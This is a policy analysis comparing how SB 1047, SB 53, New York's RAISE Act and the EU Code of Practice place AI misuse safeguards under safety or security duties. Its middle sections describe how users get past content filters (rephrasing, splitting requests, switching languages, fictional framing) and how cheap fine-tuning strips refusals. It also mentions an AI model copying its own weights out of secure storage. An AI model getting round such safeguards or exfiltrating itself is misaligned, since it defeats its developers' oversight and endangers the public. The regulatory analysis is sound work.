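# "Safety and security protocol" in frontier AI laws and codes: where misuse safeguards are placed and who enforces them

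## The texts, the terms and the question

Since 2024, California, New York and the European Union have drawn up rules on how developers of the most powerful AI models should document their precautions against disaster. The required document is called a "safety and security protocol" in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and in the first version of New York's RAISE Act. Companies that sign the relevant chapter of the EU's Code of Practice write a "Safety and Security Framework". The two later American laws, California's SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, require a "frontier AI framework".

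The wording matters in practice because most technical usage treats safety and security as separate jobs, and misuse safeguards arguably belong to both. These safeguards are measures meant to stop people from using a model to cause harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or limiting who may use it. The duty that a law or code places them under affects which failures count as violations, what a regulator has to prove and which regulator can act.

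### Frontier models and their weights

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Legislators define the term more precisely, using the amount of computation that goes into training. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses, trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later rounds of training. This definition is reproduced in *California SB 53* (2025) on AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act also required the computing to cost more than 100 million dollars, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). *SB 1047* (2024), a June 2024 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection,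 put the 10^26 threshold at roughly ten times the computation used to train any model then in existence.

The European threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Crossing it creates only a presumption that the model carries "systemic risk", the EU AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these obligations. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to revise it.

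Once training ends, a developer owns mostly a set of weights. The four American texts define a model weight in nearly identical terms, as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. Weights are stored as large computer files, and anyone who copies them can run the model on separate machines, where the filters on the developer's servers do not apply. A short round of further training may also remove the refusals that the developer built in. SB 1047 addresses this by defining "post-training modification" to include the removal of safeguards against hazardous misuse.

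### Safety, security and the measures in between

Safety usually covers harm that the model or its users do to other people, while security covers harm that outsiders or disloyal insiders do to the model by accessing it without permission, tampering with it or stealing it. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, a consultation on a voluntary code, relied on this division when it limited itself to cyber security risks *to* AI and excluded both safety and the cyber risks that stem *from* AI. On this view, breaking into a developer's network to steal a model is a security problem, but asking the same model to write an attack on a hospital's network is not, even though both are cybercrimes.

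Misuse safeguards fit this division badly. One example is a filter that blocks questions about weapons. The developer runs a second, smaller program beside the model to check each user message and draft answer, and the program stops any exchange that appears to concern, say, the production of a nerve agent. By its purpose, the filter is a safety measure, because it is meant to protect the public from what the model could explain.

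Building a misuse filter resembles security work. Users who want a blocked answer rephrase the question, split it into harmless-looking parts, switch languages or wrap it in a story (a successful trick of this kind is known as a jailbreak). The developer has to pay people to attack the filter before release, then watch for new tricks and patch the gaps. Even the EU Code, which classifies such filters under safety, requires them to withstand deliberate attack. But a user who gets past the filter hasn't broken in. They probably have an account, a password and perhaps a paid subscription, and they have permission to use the model, though not for this purpose. Whether a rule against "unauthorised access" covers this is arguable.

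The difficulty is greater for some misuse safeguards than for others. Some act on the model's behaviour, meaning what a user gets back. Developers remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, and place filters like those just described around it. All of these measures use security methods for a safety purpose.

Other safeguards govern access. A developer can offer the model only through its own servers, give vetted customers the riskier capabilities before anyone else, widen access in stages, or close the accounts of people who abuse it. It can also decline to publish the weights, which some developers release for anyone to download. Deciding who may log in is a standard security control, but a developer who vets customers is usually much more worried about what they will do to third parties than about what they will do to the model.

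Protecting a model's weights, e.g., by encrypting them, limiting which employees can access them, or monitoring for insider threats, is security in the ordinary sense. It is also a misuse safeguard, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or user vetting. But even perfect protection of the weights does not stop a subscriber from using a prompt that gets past the filters.

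Even theft does not fit neatly under security alone. The glossary in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists AI models as possible "insider threats", along with disgruntled employees and industrial spies. It also covers a model moving its own weights out of secure storage. That would be a security breach caused by the model, and so a safety failure too. The older division between safety and security assumes that the model being protected is not itself a threat.

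### Where the paired wording came from

The pairing of safety and security predates the laws and began in voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made commitments to the White House under the headings of safety, security and trust. They put testing for biological and cyber dangers before release under safety, and safeguards for unreleased model weights under security. Precautions against misuse were therefore already split between two headings, though the split had no legal consequence.

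Company safety frameworks followed. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable documents over the next eight months. Under all three, if tests show that a model has reached a stated level of dangerous capability, the company must have stronger precautions in place before it goes further. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing similar frameworks covering severe risks. By the autumn of 2025, more companies had published frameworks, and the documents had gone through several editions. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), which presents company frameworks alongside the EU Code's measures, lists versions dated between April and September 2025 from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

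Legislators built on these documents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended SB 1047 against the charge that it was onerous partly by arguing that its risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement". The findings in SB 53 describe voluntary frameworks as an industry best practice, but justify legislation on the ground that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the amended RAISE Act, repeats the finding almost word for word.

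The drafting reflects this history. None of the four American texts defines "safety" or "security" on its own; each defines the document and lists what belongs in it. The Code's glossary comes closer by dividing "systemic risk mitigations" into safety, security and governance mitigations, but it defines each kind by the commitments under which it appears. To find out where a weapons filter belongs, a reader therefore has to look at the duties.

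### Five texts, 2024 to 2026

California moved first, when its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024 despite resistance from much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, as Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a threshold based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He accepted the need for the kind of document at the centre of the bill, writing that "Safety protocols must be adopted." On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, which keeps a computing threshold but imposes lighter duties.

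New York took a similar path in less time. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes that lawmakers introduced within weeks. The replacement, which she signed on 27 March 2026, repeals the first version and adopts most of SB 53's definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) cautions that SB 53 and New York's replacement could conflict with federal policy, because an executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard".

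The European text, the Code of Practice, differs in legal character because companies choose whether to sign it. Independent experts prepared it. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act by signing and adhering to the code, though the obligations bind signatories and non-signatories alike. The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

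| Text | Dates | Document | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Passed August 2024; vetoed 29 September 2024 | Safety and security protocol | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and 100 million dollars in computing cost |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Published 10 July 2025 | Safety and Security Framework | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations) |
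| SB 53 (California) | Signed 29 September 2025; in force 1 January 2026 | Frontier AI framework | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with annual revenue over 500 million dollars |
| First RAISE Act (New York) | Signed 19 December 2025; replaced March 2026 | Safety and security protocol | Developers of a frontier model that have spent over 100 million dollars on computing to train such models |
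| Amended RAISE Act (New York) | Signed 27 March 2026; in force 1 January 2027 | Frontier AI framework | As under SB 53 |

The table gives only the main thresholds. California's SB 1047 also covered certain models made by further training a larger one, and New York's first RAISE Act covered certain smaller models trained on a larger model's output.

### Three positions and where they part

SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act each require one binding protocol covering both safety and security, and they name misuse in the cybersecurity duty. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act replace the protocol with a published framework about catastrophic risk. Misuse safeguards fall under the framework's general heading of mitigations, and its cybersecurity item concerns unreleased weights. The EU Code keeps a single framework but lists safety and security measures separately. Filters, refusals and staged access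 are on the safety list, while protection against theft and unauthorised access is on the security list.

Whether a law or code covers an incident of misuse depends on how it defines harm. The American definitions start at dozens or hundreds of casualties, or at damage of $500 million or more. If a paying customer gets past a frontier model's weapons filter and obtains usable instructions for a nerve agent, the law may therefore treat the jailbreak differently if the police discover it before anyone dies than if it leads to a mass-casualty attack.

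If the text covers the case, a regulator must still prove a breach. It might have to show that the filter was unreasonably weak, or only that the developer departed from its own published document. In Europe the issue might be whether the developer was entitled to consider the remaining risk acceptable. A developer with a poor filter and a modest, accurately worded framework would fare better under some of these tests than under others.

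It is also not obvious who would bring the case. In California, an emergency-management office receives incident reports under SB 53. New York has given that task to a new office inside its financial regulator, while the state's Attorney General can sue for breaches of the framework. In Europe, the European Commission's AI Office would bring the case.

All five texts allow a developer to omit from its published documents details that would endanger the public or weaken its safeguards. These could include how a weapons filter works, since that information would help someone trying to get round it.

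## One binding protocol for safety and security: SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act

SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act both require a protocol and working safeguards, and both prohibit releasing a model while it carries an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a kind of disaster that each text defines. Several provisions of the same law can therefore apply to one weapons filter.

### What California's protocol had to contain

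The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in the version both houses passed in August 2024, defines a safety and security protocol in section 22602(o) as the written technical and organisational rules that a developer uses to manage a model's risks throughout its life. The rules must also make compliance a condition of training, operating or possessing the model, or of letting outsiders use it, so a policy that managers could waive before a launch would not qualify. Section 22603(a)(4) also requires the developer to ensure that staff implement the protocol "as written" and to name senior people responsible for this.

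Section 22603(a)(3) lists nine requirements for the protocol, which the developer must have in place before training begins. Most importantly, the protocol must specify protections and procedures that, if they work, would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or "materially enabling" a critical harm. It must also be objective and detailed enough for an outsider to check readily whether the developer has followed it.

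Three items concern testing. The developer sets out a procedure for assessing the model and its derivatives (copies and modified versions). It explains how the procedure deals with changes that people make after training, and with the chance that someone will use the model to build another dangerous one. In the remaining items, the developer describes how it will meet its other obligations, how it intends to implement the safeguards in the bill, when it would shut the model down, and how it may change the protocol.

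The list covers misuse safeguards without using the word "misuse". They fall under the general item on safeguards and, less obviously, under the item on changes after training, which include removing such safeguards. A developer whose model refuses questions about nerve agents would still have to explain how its tests assess what the model does after someone has trained it to stop refusing.

### Two places for one safeguard

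SB 1047 also deals with misuse in two places outside the protocol. One is section 22603(a)(1), which requires "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" before training starts. These must prevent unauthorised access to the model, misuse of it, and unsafe modification of it. They must also suit the model's risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats" (patient, well-funded attackers such as the hacking units of foreign states).

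Section 22603(b)(3) applies later, before the developer releases the model or uses it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. It requires the developer to take reasonable care to implement "appropriate safeguards" that stop the model from causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The clause does not mention misuse, but refusals, filters and customer vetting fit here easily, because giving a customer weapons instructions is the clearest case of a model enabling harm. Section 22603(c) prohibits using or releasing the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains.

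The cybersecurity duty and the safeguards duty overlap, but one difference is that the cybersecurity duty applies before training. At that stage a developer cannot yet train the model to refuse requests, and can do little about misuse except control who has access to the model and monitor what they do. This suggests that the cybersecurity duty was mainly about insiders and intruders. But the clause lists misuse next to unauthorised access, and listing both would be redundant if only people without permission could misuse a model. A court could reasonably have read the clause as covering customers too.

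The safeguards duty covers only critical harm. The cybersecurity duty has no such limit, so its wording covers even ordinary fraud, and the strength of the protections depends on the "risks associated with the covered model". The cybersecurity duty applies only to derivatives that the developer controls. The safeguards duty and the ban on release apply whether or not the developer controls the derivative, which was a serious matter for developers who publish their weights.

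If a subscriber uses prompts to get past a model's weapons filter, the state's Attorney General would rely on the safeguards duty and might add the cybersecurity duty, arguing that the filter was a protection against misuse. The developer would reply that filtering a conversation isn't cybersecurity, but this would matter little because the Attorney General could still rely on the safeguards duty. If a thief copies the weights and runs the model without its filter, the cybersecurity duty plainly applies, and the Attorney General could add the safeguards duty.

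The third case is an employee who has permission to work on an unreleased model and uses it to plan an attack. Because the access is authorised and the safeguards duty may not yet have begun, the employee may be covered only by the word "misuse" in the cybersecurity clause and by a catch-all in section 22603(a)(8), which requires reasonable care against unreasonable risks of critical harm. Addressing misuse in both the cybersecurity clause and the safeguards duty therefore closes a gap, but developers could not tell from the text whether a jailbreak counted as a cybersecurity failure.

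Safeguards also had a third function in the bill, because the testing procedure took them into account "as appropriate". A model that could help to make a weapon might therefore still have been lawful to release if its filters reduced the risk enough. A weak filter could then have put a developer in breach of both the ban and the safeguards duty.

### How the wording changed between April and August 2024

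Earlier versions of the bill, which focused on misuse from the start, explain much of this arrangement. When the bill came before the Senate Judiciary Committee on 2 April 2024, its central concept was the "hazardous capability". A model had one if people could use it to cause one of the listed disasters and the disaster would be significantly harder to cause without such a model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), describes the bill's central focus as the harm such models could do "in the hands of malicious actors".

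Developers had to determine before training whether they could make a "positive safety determination". A developer could make one only if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, allowing for a safety margin and for later modifications. A model with a positive determination was exempt from most of the duties. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, made the step optional in the 16 April version and renamed it a "limited duty exemption".

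That print of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) also contains the older form of the cybersecurity clause. It already covered unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification, but it also gave examples: theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, or escape of the model weights from the developer's custody. These are all ways of losing control of the weights, so "misuse" in this clause probably meant, at first, what happens after such a loss. By August the clause no longer included the examples that had narrowed the meaning of "misuse", though the same list remained in the bill's definition of a reportable incident.

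The safeguards duty lost detail too. The April text required reasonable safeguards to prevent "an individual" from using a model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. It also required developers to keep re-examining their safeguards so that users could not "remove or bypass" them, which fairly describes a jailbreak. The August text replaces this with safeguards against the model "causing or materially enabling" harm and a yearly re-evaluation, and it doesn't mention users who get round the safeguards. The legal effect may have been small, since "materially enabling" includes help given to a person, but the April text stated the duty to resist jailbreaks more clearly.

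Most of the restructuring came from amendments that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed in June. The committee abolished the exemption, partly because it required developers to judge a model before it existed. It replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm" throughout, after observing that the bill defined each term using the other. It also removed the test of whether a harm would be significantly harder to cause without the model. Under that test, the committee wrote, the bill might not have covered a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the model's creator could have picked up a knife instead.

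Another committee amendment prohibited developers from releasing a model while an unreasonable risk remained. The earlier text required them only to "refrain" from doing so. The committee found that the dictionary definition of "refrain" suggested resisting a passing impulse, and concluded that the bill arguably required developers only to try their best.

In June, SB 1047 still required the protocol to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk. The text that passed in August requires "reasonable care" instead, which shifts the test from how confident anyone can be in the result to how the developer behaved. The later wording also comes from ordinary negligence law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that Californian law already makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care.

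### New York's version

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which clearly borrows from SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that passed, defines the protocol in section 1420(12). In it, the developer describes reasonable protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm. Paragraph (b) adds cybersecurity protections that would reduce the risk of "unauthorized access to, or misuse of," the models, "including by sophisticated actors". As in SB 1047, misuse falls under the cybersecurity clause, but here it counts only if it leads to critical harm. This excludes petty fraud, which SB 1047's clause arguably covered.

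New York's cybersecurity clause is part of the definition of a safety and security protocol, rather than a separate duty as it was in California. It binds the developer through section 1421(1)(a), which requires developers to "implement" the protocol before deployment. Unlike California's bill, the Act does not expressly require developers to implement the protocol as written, or require the protocol itself to make compliance compulsory. A developer might have argued that it had implemented a protocol by adopting it, although a court would probably have wanted to see it working.

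Paragraph (c) is clearer on misuse than anything in the Californian protocol. It requires a detailed description of the tests for whether a model poses an unreasonable risk. The tests must also cover whether someone could increase the risk of critical harm by misusing or modifying the model, running it with more computing power, combining it with other software, or using it to create another frontier model. A protocol would be incomplete if the developer tested only the model's ordinary behaviour and did not try to get weapons instructions out of it.

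Section 1421(1)(e) separately requires a developer to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deployment. It omits the words "reasonable care", so the duty applies to the safeguards themselves more than to the developer's conduct in choosing them. Section 1421(2) bans deployment that would create an unreasonable risk. The Act's rule on harm by an "intervening human actor" lists "alternative design, or security measures, or safety protocols" as ways the developer might have prevented the harm. Here too the drafters mention security and safety together without giving them separate roles.

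| Point | SB 1047 as passed | First RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| When the duties begin | Before training | Before deployment, including most internal use |
| Cybersecurity against misuse | Separate duty, § 22603(a)(1) | Part of the protocol, § 1420(12)(b) |
| Testing for misuse | Indirectly, through tests of later modifications | By name, § 1420(12)(c) |
| Safeguards before release | Reasonable care, § 22603(b)(3) | Appropriate safeguards, § 1421(1)(e) |
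| Ban at unreasonable risk | § 22603(c) | § 1421(2) |
| Capability for full shutdown | Required | Not required |
| Yearly independent audit | From January 2026 | None |
| Signed yearly statement of compliance | Required | Not required |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Included | None |
| Duties on providers of computing power | Included | None |

New York also kept the redacted publication of the protocol, access for the Attorney General, the yearly review, and test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. But its duties did not begin until the developer was ready to deploy, so they would not have covered the theft of a half-trained model's weights. In California, such a theft could have exposed the developer to a claim under the cybersecurity duty.

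The first RAISE Act did not require an independent audit when it passed the legislature. Some summaries say it did, an understandable mistake because the bill Gounardes introduced on 27 March 2025 included one. The March print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required an annual third-party compliance audit with a published report, and it protected employees who disclose serious risks. The B print of 9 June contains neither provision, and Plural's *S 6953*, a record of the bill's progress, shows that this version passed both houses three days later. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final Act also lacks the audit and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

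The March print also followed California in requiring a protocol to state its requirements with enough "detail and specificity" for a third party to readily verify compliance. The June print replaced this with a vaguer requirement that the protocol "enable" the developer or a third party to comply with the Act. Lack of specificity later became the governor's stated objection to the bill.

### The case for a binding protocol

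Supporters' best argument starts from the companies' own statements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that companies working on the most powerful models must follow appropriate safety requirements, including testing before release. He said OpenAI had spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted this testimony alongside the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, and concluded that the firms SB 1047 would regulate had already promised similar safeguards.

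Supporters wanted to make such promises binding because competition gives even a sincere developer reason to relax its standards. A company that delays a launch to strengthen its filter loses customers to a rival that does not. Gounardes (2025) said in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* that the Act would ensure that no company has an incentive "to cut corners or put profits over safety". He compared the protocol to seatbelts and airbags. In an open letter of June 2024, a group of current and former employees of frontier companies argued that companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight and that their internal governance is not enough to overcome them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection placed the letter at the start of its analysis.

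The case for acting before a disaster rests on the size of the possible harm. Liability after the fact does little good if a model has helped someone cause mass casualties, and the developer may not have enough money to compensate the victims. Gounardes cited OpenAI's finding that one of its models could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of helping novices. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported SB 1047 in statements to the California committee, with Hinton calling for "legislation with real teeth".

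A duty of care also has an advantage over a list of required measures for misuse safeguards, because jailbreaks change quickly. A statute that required a certain kind of filter would be out of date within months, and a developer could comply with it while knowing that users had found a way around it. Reasonable care requires the developer to respond to what it knows. SB 1047's author made a similar argument for an early, very open-ended reference to industry guidance, saying that nobody could yet specify all the appropriate guidelines while the field was still adapting.

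There is also a practical argument for one protocol, since a misuse filter does little good if the weights are not secure. A company with separate safety and security documents may not make clear who is responsible when one team relies on the other's precautions. A single protocol, with senior people responsible for all of it, makes that reliance harder to overlook.

Supporters of the California bill also argued for audits. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that backed the bill, told the Senate committee that big companies "should not be grading their own homework". The April version included only an optional scheme to accredit auditors. The Assembly committee's June amendments made third-party audits compulsory from 2028, and the final text moved the date up to 2026. New York's legislators removed the audit requirement from their bill, giving up the main independent check on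 whether a developer followed its own protocol.

### Industry objections and the veto

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the Senate committee that the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction" about machines running amok and required them to guard against every conceivable harm, including harm by third parties. The committee replied that leaders of the companies involved had signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. This answers the charge that the fears were invented, but it does not show that they were well founded. The objection about every conceivable harm fits the final text poorly, because by August the bill required reasonable care against a defined set of disasters and excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

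A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill unworkable and its positive safety determination a "catch-22", since a developer had to train a model to test it but supposedly could not train it without the determination. The committee correctly replied that developers only had to determine *whether* they could make the finding, and could train under a protocol if they could not. Even so, the Assembly committee removed the determination two months later.

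The coalition's objection to vagueness was stronger. The early bill required developers to incorporate all applicable guidance, some of which standards bodies had yet to write. The Senate committee agreed that the language was "arguably overly vague" and noted how often it used "reasonable". The final text only required developers to consider such guidance. It also listed factors for judging reasonable care, including how a developer's protocol compared with those of similar developers. "Reasonable" remained the main test, as it does for doctors, drivers and manufacturers, but frontier developers lacked the many decided cases that guide those groups.

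Governor Newsom's veto message focused on which models the bill covered. He warned that smaller and specialised models might be just as dangerous, and objected that the bill ignored the setting in which people use a system, such as whether it makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. He wrote that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. The Chamber of Commerce coalition had made part of this argument in April, when it complained that the bill equated size with risk.

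The bill's supporters had two answers. First, they said the threshold was meant to trigger testing. A model's average performance rises predictably with the computation used to train it, they reasoned, so nobody can rule out new dangers in a larger model without looking. Second, the final text let a state agency update the computing threshold from 2027. This was only a partial answer, because the agency could not have brought in a cheap model that specialised in biology while the cost threshold of 100 million dollars remained. The April version of the bill had partly addressed this problem by also covering models that performed similarly to the largest ones. Industry criticised that test as uncertain, the Senate committee agreed that it lacked clarity, and legislators had dropped it by June.

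Newsom's point about settings applies better to errors than to misuse. A mistake in a hospital does more damage than one in a game, but a person who wants weapons instructions can ask any product that runs on a capable model, including a shopping assistant. The risk of misuse therefore depends more on what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold than on the purpose for which a company sells it.

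### The open-source objection

Developers who publish their model weights had a separate objection about misuse safeguards, because they cannot filter questions, close accounts or switch the model off once the weights are public. The Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill would require developers to build shutdown capabilities into their models and hold them responsible for uses they could not control. It said liability should rest with the user who intended the harm.

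The June amendments addressed the part of the complaint about shutdown. A full shutdown no longer covered derivatives outside the developer's control, and developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware instead of the model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection assured the open-source community that the models it downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

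The part about liability was harder to answer, and some of the evidence came from the committee itself. Under the bill, the original developer remained responsible for a modified model until someone else had retrained it using nearly a third of the original computation. The committee doubted that developers could guarantee safety across such a wide range of modifications. It cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after further training on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). According to leaked and perhaps unreliable figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens. On these figures, retraining starts to change a model's behaviour with about one sixty-five-millionth of the original amount of data.

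If refusals can be removed that cheaply, a developer who publishes weights cannot count refusals as an "appropriate safeguard" against determined people. It could remove dangerous material from the training data or keep the weights private, and if neither was enough, the ban on release would apply. Supporters would say that this is the right result for a model that really could help cause mass casualties. The committee described the ban as reaching only extreme cases. Critics could fairly reply that nobody knew in advance which models those were, and that a cautious company would decline to publish even models well short of what the ban covered.

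The August text counted a copy fine-tuned below the computing threshold as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than ten million dollars. Read literally, this excludes copies cheaply retrained to remove refusals, so the safeguards duty would not have extended to them. The developer might still have been liable because the original model "materially enabled" the harm. The exclusion looks more like a drafting error than a deliberate concession to open-source developers, but because the bill was vetoed, no court had to decide.

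### The governor's memorandum and the end of the first RAISE Act

Governor Hochul's stated reason for demanding changes to the first RAISE Act was that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (approval message, quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She announced an agreement with the legislature under which developers would publish frameworks with standardised criteria and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

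Her objection was stronger against New York's text than it would have been against California's. Both texts rely on words such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable", but SB 1047 also listed factors for judging a developer's care, told developers which bodies' guidance to consider, and required a protocol that outsiders could check. The first RAISE Act mentions industry best practices only in connection with the yearly review, and gives no agency power to issue more detailed rules. It would have given a developer little help in deciding how strong its weapons filter had to be. Legislators could have fixed this by restoring the missing provisions, but they replaced the Act instead.

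New York changed the RAISE Act through a "chapter amendment", a practice in which the governor negotiates changes with legislative leaders and the bill's sponsor after the bill has passed (MultiState, *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*). Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reports that Hochul first proposed replacing the whole text with the language of SB 53, with minimal changes. An anonymous source told the publication that a law "always meant to be a floor" would become the ceiling. City & State (2025) described the outcome as a rewrite on the Californian model, with a few changes to strengthen it. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment because it reduced the differences between state rules for companies that operate across state lines.

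The first Act may have been in force for eight days before Hochul signed its replacement. Under its last section, it was to take effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law. Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, so the effective date was 19 March 2026, which is also the date given by the law firm Alston & Bird. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* records that the legislature sent the replacement to the governor on 20 March and that she signed it on 27 March.

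On those dates the first Act was nominally law from 19 to 26 March, including its safeguards duty and its ban on deployment. Borden Ladner Gervais' *New York Enacts A New AI Transparency Law* (2026) already gave 1 January 2027 as the effective date on 17 March, ten days before Hochul signed the replacement that set it. The replacement may also have closed this gap retroactively. Its long title, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), states that it amends the 2025 law "in relation to the effectiveness thereof". If so, the first Act was legally not in force on those eight days, although developers could not have relied on that at the time. If not, the Attorney General could in theory have sued over a deployment made in that week, under an article that the replacement had since repealed.

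## A published framework on catastrophic risk: SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act

Under section 22757.12(a) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework consists of technical and organisational protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, meaning mass-casualty or billion-dollar harms to which a model contributes in one of several listed ways. Section 1421(1) of the amended RAISE Act uses the same verbs and definition. Neither law directly requires a developer to put safeguards on a model or prohibits the release of a dangerous one.

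A developer's duty to run a weapons filter therefore depends largely on what it has written about the filter.

### The ten items

The framework must cover ten matters, which both laws list in the same order. California numbers them and New York gives them letters.

| Item | What the developer must describe | What it could cover in cases of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / (a) | How it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices | Outside guidance on testing filters or vetting customers |
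| 2 / (b) | The thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses them | How much help with a weapon is too much |
| 3 / (c) | The mitigations it applies, based on those assessments | Refusals, filters, customer vetting, staged access |
| 4 / (d) | How it reviews the assessments and the adequacy of mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house | Whether a filter is good enough for launch |
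| 5 / (e) | Its use of third parties to assess risks and the effectiveness of mitigations | Outside testers who try to jailbreak the model |
| 6 / (f) | When it updates the framework, and when a modified model needs new disclosures | Changes that make a model more useful to attackers |
| 7 / (g) | Cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer | Theft of a model by someone who wants to run it without filters |
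| 8 / (h) | How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | An attack in which a model gave material help |
| 9 / (i) | Internal governance that ensures it carries out these processes | Who is responsible for the filter |
| 10 / (j) | How it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models | An employee who plans an attack with an unreleased model |

Items 2 to 5 are the most relevant to misuse. For example, a developer might set a threshold at the point where a model can guide someone without chemistry training through making a nerve agent, and test each new model against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer applies the filters and account checks described in its framework, and its managers consider before launch whether these are adequate. Outside testers may then try to get past these safeguards.

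At each of these steps the developer sets the standard, choosing the threshold, the test and the mitigation. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, the bill only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. "Whether" may overstate the developer's freedom, because a document that described no mitigations probably wouldn't meet the bill's definition of a framework, which calls for protocols to "mitigate" risk. But a framework with one weak filter would meet the definition if the developer described the filter accurately.

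Item 5 is even looser. A developer must describe its approach to using third parties, but the laws don't explicitly require it to use any.

### Where misuse safeguards fit

Neither law contains the word "misuse" or "safeguard". The word "malicious" appears once, in finding (j) of SB 53, where the California Legislature expresses concern that advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions". It gives AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. Finding 7 of the New York State Senate's text repeats the sentence only as far as "catastrophic risks". Findings explain why a legislature acted and don't impose duties, so even in California no operative provision mentions people who deliberately misuse a model.

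The laws cover misuse safeguards through their definition of catastrophic risk. The first kind of conduct it lists is a model's "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Because a person receives that assistance, a framework that covered only malfunctions would omit most of this category. A filter against weapons questions is therefore a mitigation under item 3.

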